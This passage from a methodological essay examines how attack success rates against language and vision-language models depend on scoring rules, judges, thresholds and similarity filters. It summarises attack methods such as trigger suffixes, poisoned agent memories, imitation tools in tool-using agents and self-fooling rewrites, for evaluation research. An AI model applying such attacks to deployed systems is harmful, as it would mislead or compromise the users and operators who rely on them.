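If that inference is right, GPT-4 answered 11 questions correctly before the attack and one after it. Its ASR of 90.91% is 10 out of 11, with a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 98% by the Wilson method, which suits small samples. Gemma2-9B's ASR of 40% would be 2 out of 5, with an interval of about 12% to 77%. These figures are too imprecise to rank the models.

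More recent work uses larger samples. *Antares-Smaug* (2026), which attacks a model that picks from a list of options, also counts success only among items the model answered correctly before the attack. Its strongest attack had a success rate of 85.6%, with a 95% interval of 82.5% to 88.9%. Six of the seven systems tested by Birur and colleagues correctly answered at least 90% of the 240 records before the attack, leaving at least 216 items for each.

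The small sample is unlikely to explain the whole gap between GSM8K and SQuAD. If every model saw 40 questions, the 12 models together gave 158 correct clean answers on GSM8K and lost 130 of them (82%) under attack. The pooled figure for SQuAD is 24%. If the models all saw the same 40 questions, the 158 answers are not independent, but chance alone is still unlikely to produce a difference this large.

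A correct answer may be unstable even without an attack. One experiment in the first version varied how widely the attack searched for rewordings. This setting cannot affect the clean answers, yet Llama 3.2-3B's clean accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 25% to 55% over five runs, while on SQuAD it stayed between 25% and 27%. Either the GSM8K runs used different questions, or the model gave different answers to the same ones.

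If a model's answers vary between runs, asking the same question again can look like a successful attack. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, regardless of the wording. Of the questions it gets right the first time, it will get about 70% wrong the second time. The ASR would then be about 70%, even though the questions hadn't changed. Real models are more consistent than this. A study can measure the effect by asking the original questions twice and reporting the share of correct answers lost. Studies are especially likely to need this control when answers depend on several steps the model doesn't write out.

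### Attacks reported by answer type in 2026

The models in both studies are several generations old. More recent attacks cover different kinds of answers, but comparisons of those answers leave the effect of length unclear.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, tested triggers, which are short pieces of text that make a model less useful when added to an ordinary request. Their method, EndoUT, searches for a trigger that makes the first token of the model's usual response less likely. It chooses one trigger for each model, without using any benchmark answers, and adds it unchanged to every test question.

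The paper is from 2026, but the four models it tested date from 2024: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. EndoUT lowered their scores by an average of 40.2 percentage points across nine benchmarks. The paper also tested other attacks, including GCG (which searches for harmful suffixes), a set of hand-written distractions, and a method that tampers with the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model).

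The table shows the share of the original score lost on three benchmarks. GSM8K asks for a number, ARC asks for one of several options, and IFEval tests whether a longer response follows explicit instructions:

| Attack | GSM8K | ARC | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EndoUT | 70.5% | 73.9% | 51.3% |
| GCG | 48.1% | 45.9% | 27.1% |
| Hand-written distractions | 41.4% | 1.3% | 31.4% |
| System prompt poisoning | 21.4% | 63.3% | −0.7% |

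The first two rows fit the idea that short answers are easier to change, but the last two do not. Hand-written distractions did serious damage on GSM8K and almost none on ARC, while system prompt poisoning did about three times as much damage on ARC as on GSM8K. Both benchmarks have short answers, so something else about the task or the attack must account for the difference.

Each benchmark used its own scorer, which also limits the comparison. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, EndoUT's loss of 36.2 points is 59.4% of the original score. This implies a fall from about 61% to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. If the model keeps choosing options, its score has little room to fall further. GSM8K has no comparable floor, and IFEval checks compliance with instructions rather than one correct fact.

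Wu and colleagues also had three people review 1,000 responses whose scores had fallen, 250 from each model. Much of the loss did not come from replacing a correct token with a wrong one. For Qwen, 88% of the failures were responses that collapsed into very short output. For Mistral, 97% were long, off-task responses. For Gemma, 63% were problems with format or answer extraction. Only Llama's failures were mostly wrong answers in an acceptable form (61%).

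The token-corruption model describes Llama's typical failure better than the other three. A response that collapses before giving any answer fails whether the reference has one token or 20. Format failures depend on the extraction step, so some might become successes under a more flexible scorer. Breaking ASR down by failure type would therefore explain more than breaking it down only by dataset.

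Other 2026 papers use different criteria for different kinds of answers, or vary the length of something other than the answer. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) counts a classification as correct if the label is still right after the attack, but counts a generated response as correct if a guard model classifies it as safe. A lower attack success rate on generated text could therefore result from a lenient guard model, and a safe answer can still be factually wrong.

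*SEP-Attack* (2026) compares attacks on short and long inputs, but the answers in those tests are all single labels. Against one defended model, its attack improved on rival methods by 3.3% on a short-text dataset and by 40.2% on a long-text one. Longer inputs may give an attacker more words to change, but that doesn't affect the length of the model's answer.

Attack success can also vary widely when answer length stays the same. In *Antares-Smaug*, five wordings of one type of attack succeeded between 27% and 45% of the time against a fine-tuned model. Across several types of injected text, the average success rate was 30.4% on the development sets but 12.7% on a new set with 12 options. The model had to choose an option in every case.

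None of these 2026 attacks isolates the effect of answer length. A direct test would give the same model the same adversarial texts twice, once asking for a bare answer and once for a full sentence. The scorer would check for the same number or name in both answers, and the prompts would either both allow working or both forbid it. Repeating the test on the original questions would show how many correct answers each format loses without any attack.

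## How the success rule changes the reported attack success rate

A reported attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many correct answers the attack turned wrong and on how often the scorer misjudged the answers given under attack. Researchers can separate these two effects with a short formula, use it to calculate how far two scorers can disagree about the same attack, and rearrange it to estimate the true rate.

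### How scorer errors enter the rate

Take the items that the model answered correctly before the attack, and assume for now that everyone agrees which ones they are. Let w be the share whose attacked answers are truly wrong, which is the true ASR. Let s be the share of wrong answers that the scorer rejects, and f the share of right answers that it also rejects. The rejected answers are then a mixture of real and false successes:

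reported ASR = s × w + f × (1 − w)

The earlier formula for over-strict exact match is the special case in which s is 1.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attack makes 40% of the answers wrong. A strict string matcher rejects nearly all the wrong answers (s = 0.99) but also a fifth of the right ones (f = 0.20), so the reported success rate is 0.40 × 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 52%. A lenient similarity threshold rarely rejects a right answer (f = 0.02), but it rejects only 30% of the wrong ones (s = 0.30), because a wrong answer that keeps most of the reference's wording usually scores above the threshold. The reported rate is then 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.02, or 13%.

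The same two scorers give these results for other attacks:

| True ASR | Strict matcher reports | Lenient threshold reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 28% | 5% |
| 40% | 52% | 13% |
| 70% | 75% | 22% |
| 100% | 99% | 30% |

With the lenient threshold, an attack that spoils every answer can't score above 30%. The two kinds of error cancel only when w equals f / (f + 1 − s), which is 95% for the strict matcher and 3% for the lenient threshold. The strict matcher therefore overstates almost any realistic ASR, and the lenient threshold understates it.

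Scorer errors also make differences in ASR look smaller. When the true ASR, w, rises by 10 points, the reported rate rises by 10 × (s − f) points, which is 7.9 for the strict matcher and 2.8 for the lenient threshold. A defense that cuts the true ASR from 40% to 20% would appear to cut it by about 16 points under the strict matcher and about 6 under the lenient threshold.

Suppose a scorer counts a fraction s of spoiled answers and a fraction f of unspoiled answers as successful attacks. If s and f are the same for every attack, the scorer ranks attacks correctly as long as s is larger than f. But some attacks change the form of the answers more than others. Suppose attack A truly spoils 40% of answers and leaves their format alone, so f is 0.05. Attack B spoils only 30% but makes the model write long explanations, which raises f to 0.30. With s at 0.99 for both, the scorer reports success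 rates of 43% for A and 51% for B, so it ranks the weaker attack higher.

### Estimating the true rate from hand-labeled answers

If people label a sample of attacked answers as right or wrong, researchers can measure s and f and solve the formula for w:

w = (reported ASR − f) / (s − f)

This correction gives (0.516 − 0.20) / 0.79 = 0.40 for the strict matcher and (0.132 − 0.02) / 0.28 = 0.40 for the lenient threshold. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

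The correction magnifies uncertainty because it divides by s − f. If R is the reported ASR and SE stands for standard error, then approximately:

SE(w) = √[SE(R)² + w² × SE(s)² + (1 − w)² × SE(f)²] / (s − f)

Suppose the experiment has 400 attacked answers, and people separately label 100 wrong and 100 right answers to measure s and f. The corrected estimate for the strict matcher is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 49%. For the lenient threshold, the interval is about 22% to 58%. The correction removes the bias in both cases, but the lenient threshold's interval is wider because it separates wrong answers from right ones less well.

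A simpler way to estimate w is to have people label 200 attacked answers chosen at random, which gives an estimate to within about 7 points without any scorer. The correction is most useful when researchers reuse one set of labels for many attacks, but it is also most likely to be wrong then, because s and f may have changed from one attack to the next. An impossible result can be a sign of such a change. With s = 0.99 and f = 0.20, a reported ASR of 15% gives a corrected rate of −6%, which suggests that the scorer rejects fewer right answers in this experiment than it did in the labeled sample.

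Many attacks search for a successful wording by trying one candidate after another until the scorer rejects the model's answer. If the scorer rejects 2% of right answers, and its errors on different candidates are independent, an attack with 20 attempts has a 33% chance of finding a false success even if the model never makes a mistake. The value of f measured on randomly chosen answers is then far too low for the answers that the attack selects. To correct for this, researchers can have people label the final answers or check them with a second scorer that the search did not use.

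### How the scorer selects the questions

The scorer also determines which answers count as right before the attack, although the formula treats these as agreed. Two scorers can therefore compute their rates over different questions, and the rates can differ even if both scorers judge every answer after the attack correctly.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, 40 with a number and 40 with a sentence. A strict scorer accepts all the numbers but only ten of the sentences, so it calculates the attack success rate (ASR) over 50 questions. The attack then spoils 20 of the numbers and eight of the sentences, including two of the ten that the strict scorer accepted. If people judge every attacked answer, the ASR is 28/80, or 35%, over all the correctly answered questions, but 22/50, or 44%, over those the strict scorer accepted. The second rate is higher because the attack spoils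 numbers more often than sentences, and numbers make up 80% of the answers the strict scorer accepted but only half of all the correct answers.

A lenient scorer includes some items that the model got wrong even before the attack. With the invented error rates above, the lenient threshold accepts about 78 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. If the model repeats those 14 wrong answers under attack, the scorer accepts them again, so they increase the denominator without adding successes and lower the reported rate from 13% to 11%. If the model gives different wrong answers instead, the scorer may reject some of them and count those items as successful attacks, even though the original answers were already wrong.

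Mistakes that a scorer repeats before and after an attack can also cancel out. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered images slightly to make models that process both images and text misread them. They scored answers to questions about the images with exact match and with soft accuracy, which gives partial credit based on how many human annotators gave the same answer. Averaged over six commercial models, clean accuracy was 50.3% under exact match and 60.7% under soft accuracy. The strongest attack cut these figures to 12.1% and 16.1%. The scorers differ by ten points on clean accuracy, but the relative loss is nearly the same, at 76% and 73%. (These losses are not ASRs, because the attacked accuracy may include questions that the models first got wrong.)

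Soft accuracy still compares short strings, so this agreement is weak evidence of what would happen with a semantic metric. To compare scorers fairly, researchers can use the same list of initially correct items for every scorer, ideally one based on human labels. They could also keep only the items that every scorer marks correct before the attack, but those are the easiest answers to score, and the attack may work differently on the rest.

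### Any fall in the score, or a fall to zero

Metrics such as token F1 give partial credit, so researchers have to decide how far the score must fall before an attack counts as a success. *ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports two definitions of success. It tests attacks on systems that store notes from past conversations and retrieve the most relevant ones when a user asks a question. The attack adds misleading notes to this memory. It succeeds on a question under the first definition if the answer's score falls at all, and under the second if the score falls from above zero to zero.

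In one of their examples, the question is when a woman named Gina launched an advertising campaign, and the reference answer is "29 January, 2023". Suppose the clean answer matches it exactly. Here is how the two definitions would treat three invented attacked answers, using token F1:

| Attacked answer | Token F1 | Any fall | Fall to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on 29 January 2023" (correct) | 0.86 | success | failure |
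| "30 January 2023" (wrong) | 0.67 | success | failure |
| "There is no information about that" (wrong) | 0 | success | success |

In the formula, s and f are both high when any fall in the score counts as a success, because one extra word is enough to lower it. Requiring the score to fall to zero makes f low but also reduces s, because a wrong date with the right month and year keeps part of its score.

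Counting any fall in score as a success also counts random variation. If an attack changed only the wording of the answers, some scores would rise and others would fall, but only the falls would count toward the ASR. Clean scores that are already perfect can't rise.

Piehl and colleagues computed both rates with four metrics. BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 count shared words, much as token F1 does. The table shows the results for the small model Llama 3.2 with a memory system called Mem0. The contradiction attack adds notes that contradict stored facts, and the general negation attack adds notes claiming that no information exists on a topic:

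| Metric | Contradiction: any fall | Contradiction: to zero | General negation: any fall | General negation: to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 78.6% | 59.1% | 90.3% | 75.1% |
| BLEU-1 | 75.9% | 55.9% | 86.4% | 73.2% |
| ROUGE-1 | 76.7% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 72.6% |
| Exact match | 75.4% | 75.4% | 91.3% | 91.3% |

Exact match gives the same attack success rate under both definitions of success because its score can only fall from one to zero. For the other three metrics, changing the definition shifts the rate by 13 to 22 points. Under the same definition, the rates from these three metrics differ by at most four points.

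The rows also cover different questions. The two definitions don't specify the denominator, but readers can infer it from the printed rates. For this model and memory system, the F1 rates for all five attacks are consistent with whole numbers of questions out of 760, and the exact-match rates with whole numbers out of 126. These totals are probably the numbers of questions that scored above zero before the attack. Exact match accepted only 2% to 12% of the clean answers, depending on question type. Its ASR therefore seems to use about a sixth as many questions as the F1 rate, so the similar figures in the "any fall" columns do not show that the two metrics agree about individual answers.

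Contradiction also lowered the system's average F1 from 23.6 to 11.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. A paper could correctly report the same attack as a loss of 12 F1 points, a relative loss of 52%, an ASR of 59% or an ASR of 79%, depending on the definition it uses.

### Fixed checks and semantic judges

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule-based scorer with a semantic one on models that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software. Success here usually means that the model took an unsafe action or disclosed something, but the success rate is calculated the same way as when success means a wrong answer. The rule-based scorer looked for specific events in the record of tool calls. The semantic scorer was a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which read the record and decided whether the attack had achieved its aim.

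The comparison covered four models and six types of attack, each with five scenarios. The average attack success rate was 76.7% with the fixed checks and 83.3% with the judge. The judge gave the higher rate for all four models, by 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points.

With one run per scenario, each model has 30 trials, so a single trial changes its success rate by 3.3 percentage points. Over all 120 trials, the fixed checks counted 92 successes and the judge counted 100. The eight extra successes came from one attack, which offers the model a tool whose name imitates a legitimate one. For every model, the fixed checks gave this attack a success rate of 60% and the judge gave it 100%. Across the other five attacks, the judge's rate was higher in some cases and lower in others, and the differences cancel exactly.

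For the imitation attack, the fixed check tested only whether the model had called the false tool, while the judge also considered whether the model had trusted or acted on the tool's output. The 6.7-point gap therefore comes mostly from different definitions of success for one attack, and it doesn't show that semantic judges generally report higher rates.

Birhan and colleagues say they matched the configurations, but it isn't clear that they applied both scorers to the same runs. If they didn't, some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. They repeated another experiment of the same size per model four times, and the standard deviation of the ASR reached 3.3 points with the standard agent design.

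A second comparison avoids this problem. Birhan and colleagues had two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, score the same saved records from the main benchmark. The judges agreed on 84.2% of 1,892 trials. Here are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model under attack | ASR, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | ASR, GPT-5.5 as judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.5% | 35.2% | 85.0% |
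| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.0% | 41.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.9% | 49.8% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 74.1% | 50.5% | 74.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84.0% | 80.3% | 94.4% |

The choice of judge changes Llama's ASR by almost 24 points. Llama's ASR is 40 points higher than Sonnet's under the first judge but less than 10 points higher under the second.

The agreement rate doesn't predict these shifts well because it ignores the direction of the disagreements. The judges disagreed on about a quarter of Llama's trials, and in nearly all of those only Claude Haiku scored a success. They disagreed almost as often on Sonnet's trials, but about a third of those disagreements went in the opposite direction from the rest, so the ASR moved by only seven points. These comparisons don't show which judge is more accurate. As Birhan and colleagues acknowledge, an ASR scored by a language model reflects what that judge counts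 as a success. Researchers could use hand-labeled records to estimate s and f for each judge and each model.

### Moving the threshold

When the scorer produces a continuous score, s and f depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold, like using any stricter scorer, increases the reported success rate of an untargeted attack and decreases that of a targeted one. A researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can therefore change the rate substantially in either direction.

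The image attacks by Nie and colleagues are targeted. They alter one image so that a model will describe it as if it were another. A language model then rates from 0 to 1 how similar this description is to the victim model's description of the target image. If N is the number of examples, the ASR at threshold τ is:

ASR(τ) = 100 × (number of examples with a score above τ) / N

The main results use a threshold of 0.5. According to the scoring instructions, a score between 0.5 and 0.7 means the descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or lack some details. Many results are partial matches of this kind, mixing elements of the original and target images. In one example, the original image showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a grassy field. Claude described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a boat on top. The attack clearly put sheep into the description,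 but whether it succeeded depends on how much of the rest of the description has to match the target.

Nie and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 for their own attack and for an earlier one, FOA-Attack, on 19 models. Both attacks' success rates fell as the threshold rose. The new attack stayed ahead over most of the range, but at the strictest thresholds many of the rates approached zero and the gaps narrowed. This is good evidence that its lead over FOA-Attack doesn't depend on setting the threshold at 0.5. They did not vary the threshold for M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, the two stronger competing attacks in the main results, so the rankings of those two could still depend on it.

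Two attacks with the same average similarity can rank differently at different thresholds, so a full curve of success rate against threshold is more informative than one rate plus an average score. Suppose every answer from one attack has a similarity of 0.6, while a second attack produces 60 answers at 0.9 and 40 at 0.15, which also average 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, the first attack succeeds every time and the second succeeds 60% of the time. At 0.7, the first never succeeds and the second still succeeds 60% of the time.

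Published results show milder mismatches between average similarity and success rate. Against the model Kimi K2.5, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack had almost identical average similarities, 0.628 and 0.632, but success rates of 67.8% and 76.2%. Against Claude 4.6, M-Attack-V2 had the higher average similarity (0.643 versus 0.627) but a slightly lower success rate (76.4% versus 76.7%).

### Average similarity between clean and attacked answers

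Some studies report no success rate. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) asked three models what was shown in each of 100 images, before and after altering the images very slightly. They compared the two descriptions of each image with BERTScore and with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They treated a lower average score as evidence of a stronger attack.

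Because it has no reference answer, this procedure measures how much the output changed and not whether it became wrong.

Suppose one attack makes a model reword all 100 descriptions without introducing an error, and each new description has a BERTScore of 0.90 against the old one. A second attack leaves 90 descriptions unchanged and makes the model use the wrong key noun in the other ten, which score 0.97. The average scores are 0.90 and 0.997. If a lower average means a stronger attack, the first is much stronger, although it caused no errors and the second caused ten.

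The examples that Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues print include real errors. Under their attack, one model described an ambulance as an unrelated car crash, and another produced meaningless text for a coastal scene. The attack probably made many descriptions wrong, but the average doesn't show how many. The images came from ImageNet, where every picture has a label for its main object, so a scorer could have checked whether each description named that object before and after the attack.

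The two metrics also gave very different impressions of the same outputs. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues reported how much further their attack reduced similarity than the strongest rival did, as a percentage:

| Model | Extra reduction in BERTScore | Extra reduction in ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.9% to 19.7% | 30.5% to 97.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | up to 7.5% | up to 18.9% |
| Gemma 3 | up to 0.8% | up to 3.1% |

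The new attack does better on both metrics for all three models, but the sizes of the reductions are hard to interpret because a percentage reduction depends on how low a metric normally goes. Two unrelated English texts have an average raw BERTScore of about 0.83, but their ROUGE-L can be close to zero. If an attack replaced every description with unrelated text, the raw BERTScore would fall by about 17% and ROUGE-L by nearly 100%.

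### Repeat runs and harmless paraphrases

Repeating the clean run, the control suggested earlier for unstable answers, gives a baseline for the attack. Suppose 15% of the initially correct items are wrong on the repeat and 40% are wrong under attack. The attack has added 25 percentage points to the error rate. If instability and the attack act independently, the attack caused errors in (0.40 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or 29%, of the items that would otherwise have stayed correct.

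Repeat runs are necessary even with the temperature at zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely next token instead of sampling. Birhan and colleagues used this setting in their main benchmark and ran each of an attack's five scenarios three times. An attack that intercepts messages between the model and its tools had a success rate of 6.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, or one success in 15 trials, so the scenario that succeeded once must have failed in its other two runs.

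A single run can also mislead researchers about a defense. Birhan and colleagues tested whether models resist attacks better when they review their own progress before each action. In the run reported in the main text, this lowered GPT-5.5's ASR by 6.7 points. Over four runs, the average reduction was only 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 5.0.

For written answers, it helps to report both how often the output text changes and how often the extracted answer changes. A model might reword 60 of 80 correct answers on a second run but give a different number in only four of them. A scorer that reliably extracts the number would then show a 5% loss, while one that compares whole strings could show a loss of up to 75%, most of it caused by the scoring method.

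The second control is to score harmless paraphrases of the input, which preserve the correct answer and were not selected for their effect on the model. Repeat runs measure the variation that occurs with the wording fixed, and paraphrases add the effect of changing the wording. Suppose the strict matcher shows a loss of 5% on repeats, 22% on paraphrases and 52% under attack. Reading the rejected answers to the paraphrases helps explain the 22%. If most are correct, the 22% is largely an estimate of f, and much of the attack's apparent success may also come from the matcher rejecting correct answers. If most are wrong, the model is sensitive to ordinary rewording, and only the additional loss under attack should be attributed to the attack. In image attacks, random noise of the same strength can serve as the control.

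The control needs as many attempts as the attack. If an attack tries 20 wordings and keeps the best, comparing it with one paraphrase is unfair.

### Intervals and published answers

A confidence interval shows how much a rate might vary with a different sample of questions. In the original invented test, where 30 of 80 correct answers were lost, the ASR of 37.5% has a 95% interval of about 28% to 48%. But this interval does not account for scoring errors. With 400 attacked answers, the strict matcher's 52% has an interval of about 47% to 56%, and the lenient threshold's 13% has an interval of about 10% to 17%. Neither interval includes the true rate of 40%, and adding more questions would narrow both around the wrong values.

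The calculation should also allow for related trials. In the comparison of fixed checks with a judge, all eight extra successes came from one attack, so treating the 120 trials as independent would overstate the evidence. Resampling whole attacks instead of single trials would give a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty, although six attacks are too few to estimate it precisely. The same problem arises when a study rewords each question several times.

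Papers also need to say how they score missing output. Birhan and colleagues counted 25 trials that ended in a provider error as failed attacks. In a test of answer accuracy, a scorer that treats an empty output as a wrong answer would count the same errors as successful attacks. These errors made up only 0.7% of their trials, but the share could be larger when attacks trigger content filters or exhaust a length limit.

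Publishing the raw answers lets other researchers change the scorer while keeping everything else fixed, as Birhan and colleagues did when they gave saved records to a second judge. Rerunning the attack is not a good substitute because companies update the models behind their services. Nie and colleagues say that reproducing their evaluation requires the sampled image pairs, captions, random seeds, model versions, inference settings and raw responses. For attacks on text, the equivalent files would contain the original input, the adversarial text, the reference answer and both full outputs for every item, including items the scorer excluded because it judged the clean answer wrong.

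## Semantic similarity as a test of the attack text itself

A math test might ask, "Maya has 12 stickers. On Friday she gives 5 stickers as a birthday present. How many stickers does she have now?" The answer is 12 − 5 = 7. If an attack changes "gives" to "gets", the correct answer becomes 12 + 5 = 17. Exact match still uses 7 as the reference, so it records a successful attack when a model correctly answers 17, and treats a model that overlooks the new verb and answers 7 as robust.

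No improvement in scoring the answers can fix this, because the reference answer no longer belongs to the question. Let v be the share of adversarial texts that keep the original answer correct, and w the share of those on which the model goes wrong. On the remaining texts, let u be the share of answers that differ from the old reference. Then, if the scorer makes no other mistakes:

reported ASR = v × w + (1 − v) × u

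Suppose v is 0.8. A capable model fails on 10% of the valid texts and detects nearly every change of meaning, so u is 0.95 and its reported attack success rate (ASR) is 0.08 + 0.19 = 27%. A weaker model fails on 20% of the valid texts but often misses changes of meaning, so u is 0.50 and its ASR is 0.16 + 0.10 = 26%. The capable model looks slightly more vulnerable, although it fails on half as many valid texts.

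As with scorer errors, trying many wordings makes the problem worse. If an edit changes the correct answer, a good model's response will look wrong, so the search can keep that edit as a successful attack.

### Three common tests of the edited text

Researchers usually test adversarial texts in one or more of these ways:

- They compute the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the original and the edited text, often with a model called the Universal Sentence Encoder.
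- They compute BERTScore between the two texts and reject the edit if the score is below a cut-off.
- They limit the share of words that the edit may change.

Changing "gives" to "gets" in the sticker question alters one of its 21 words, or less than 5%. With punctuation, the question has about 24 tokens. If the two verbs have a similarity of 0.8 and everything else matches perfectly, the simplified formula from earlier gives a BERTScore of 0.992. A faithful rewrite, such as "Maya starts with 12 stickers and parts with 5 of them on Friday as a birthday present. How many are left?", changes far more words and would score lower. A 15% limit on changed words would reject this rewrite but accept the verb swap, even though the swap reverses the meaning.

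These tests are still in use in 2026. *RL-ATTACK* reports embedding similarity and the percentage of tokens changed, but sets no threshold for either. Its training reward can include a similarity term, but that term has a weight of zero in the experiments, so the attack learns only to lower a classifier's confidence in the correct label.

One of its tasks is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. Suppose the first sentence says two men are playing football in a park, and the second says they are outdoors. Changing "outdoors" to "indoors" makes the original label wrong, so a classifier is right to change its prediction. On three such datasets, the attack cut accuracy to about 2% or less while changing 3% to 5% of tokens, with average similarities of 0.65 to 0.73. It is impossible to tell from those averages how many of the successful attacks changed the correct label.

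*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two measures and also builds them into the attack. Its search favors texts with a high quality score, which gives a weight of 50% to changing fewer words, 25% to embedding similarity, and 25% to grammar and fluency together. High values on the two measures therefore partly result from optimizing for them, so confirming that the meaning survived requires an independent check.

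### Opposites that pass and rewrites that shouldn't

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a reversal in meaning that similarity metrics miss. One sentence says that a project was a complete success and exceeded all expectations, while the other says that it was a complete failure and fell short of them. The pair gets a BERTScore of 0.964 and a sentence-embedding cosine of 0.82 because, as explained earlier, words that fit the same gap in a sentence tend to have similar embeddings.

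Sultana and colleagues contrast this with one of their own attack texts. The original spam message announces an important customer service notice from a company called Premier and gives a number to call. The rewrite says changes to a billing process may affect the reader's monthly subscription and asks them to call the same number. Its BERTScore is only 0.829 and its cosine similarity is 0.29, so any cut-off low enough to accept this rewrite also accepts the opposite sentences.

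The example shows that the metrics can't detect opposites, but they may still have been right about the spam. The rewrite drops the company's name and adds a billing story. Although its meaning has changed, it is still spam, so the reference label still applies. That may be enough for a classifier, but adding a story to a question with a specific answer could easily change the correct answer.

Sultana and colleagues use a language model to check similarity instead. It rates how similar the attack text is to the original from 1 to 10, and the attack must reach a set minimum. With GPT-4o as the checker, the two sentences about the project get a 1. But the checker accepts other changes that matter. One edit in an attack on a hate-speech detector replaced an insult with the word "person", which removed much of what made the message offensive. If the detector then classifies the message as harmless,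 it may be correct. The average similarity rating for GPT-4o's hate-speech edits was 8.6, well above the minimum of 7, and the reported ASR was 97%.

A fake-news example closely resembles the sticker question. In the original, a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company, while in the edited version he "supported" it. If another part of government made the decision, the original claim is false but the edited one could still be true. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their edits often soften offensive messages, and that some fake-news edits insert invented scenarios and still get high ratings.

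### What a stricter cut-off changes

Xu, Kong and colleagues studied the effect of the cut-off on ASR in 2023. In *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (2023), they describe PromptAttack, which asks a model to rewrite an input so that the model itself will misclassify it. An edit has to pass a filter:

- the share of changed words must be at most τ₁;
- the BERTScore against the original must be at least τ₂.

If the edit fails either condition, the filter restores the original text. The ASR covers only items the model originally got right, so a rejected edit normally counts as a failed attack.

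Xu and colleagues set τ₁ at 15% for changes to letters and words, and put no limit on changed words when the attack rewrites whole sentences. For τ₂, they used the average BERTScore of the texts in the Adversarial GLUE benchmark. This makes the new texts about as similar to their originals as the benchmark's texts are, but it doesn't test whether people would give texts just above the threshold the same label as the originals.

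They then varied τ₂. On QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, PromptAttack's success rate against GPT-3.5 was 49% with the ordinary filter and still almost 48% with a cut-off of 0.95. Adversarial GLUE's rate was 22% without a filter but below 10% at 0.95. (The comparison is approximate for PromptAttack, because the threshold study removed the limit on changed words.)

PromptAttack tries up to nine kinds of edit on each input and, among those that fool the model, keeps the one with the highest BERTScore. Its texts therefore survive a strict cut-off partly because the attack selects them by the same metric, which does not necessarily show that they are better adversarial texts. The strict cut-off also discards much of a benchmark whose curators had already removed examples with changed meanings. Whether a text passes at 0.95 can depend on how many words it changes rather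 than on whether it keeps the original meaning.

It is hard to say whether some of PromptAttack's small edits preserve meaning. Adding a random username to a film review doesn't change the opinion, but adding a smiling emoticon, which the paper presents as a simple way to fool GPT-3.5, is less clearly neutral when the task is to judge sentiment.

PromptAttack's high success rates are also out of date. Sultana and colleagues ran it without either filter on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and it succeeded on at most 1.2% of items in each of five classification datasets.

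Their own attack shows how much a language-model rating can matter. Raising the minimum rating from 5 to 7 cut the ASR from 63% to 41% for Llama-3-70B on text-message spam, and from 71% to 60% for GPT-4o on fake news. But GPT-4o's ASR on hate speech rose from 95% to 97%. A stricter filter can't add successes to a fixed set of texts, so this rise must come from variation between runs of the attack. Some of the falls may include such variation too.

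### Checking whether the original label survives

Guo and colleagues add a more direct test. They give the adversarial texts to GPT-4o and calculate a consistency rate:

consistency rate = texts that GPT-4o gives the original label / all adversarial texts

If a review was positive before the edit and GPT-4o still calls it positive, the edit probably preserved the opinion. These are the results for their attack on a BERT classifier, with the smallest number of queries they allowed:

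| Dataset | Average length in words | Words changed | Embedding similarity | GPT-4o accuracy on originals | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 20 | 14.0% | 0.85 | 91.5% | 66.2% |
| AG (news topics) | 43 | 14.3% | 0.85 | 89.4% | 87.4% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 152 | 8.2% | 0.93 | 98.4% | 94.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 4.2% | 0.97 | 93.3% | 91.9% |

The first two datasets have almost the same similarity and the same share of changed words, but their consistency rates differ by 21 points. The topic of a news story usually shows in many of its words, while the opinion in a 20-word review may depend on one adjective. A similarity cut-off that works for one task can therefore fail on another.

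Even within a dataset, similarity doesn't always rank attacks by how well they preserve the label. On AG, an older attack called HLA had the lowest average similarity (0.67) of the five attacks Guo and colleagues compared. But its consistency rate was 79%, higher than the 76% and 73% of two attacks with similarities of 0.73 and 0.72.

GPT-4o makes mistakes, and an adversarial text could mislead it in the same way as the target. Guo and colleagues therefore asked ten volunteers to label edited versions of 50 reviews from each of two datasets, with a larger query allowance for the attacks. On MR, the volunteers gave the original label 63% to 70% of the time, depending on the attack. On IMDB, they did so 87% to 91% of the time for four of the five attacks and 64% of the time for HLA.

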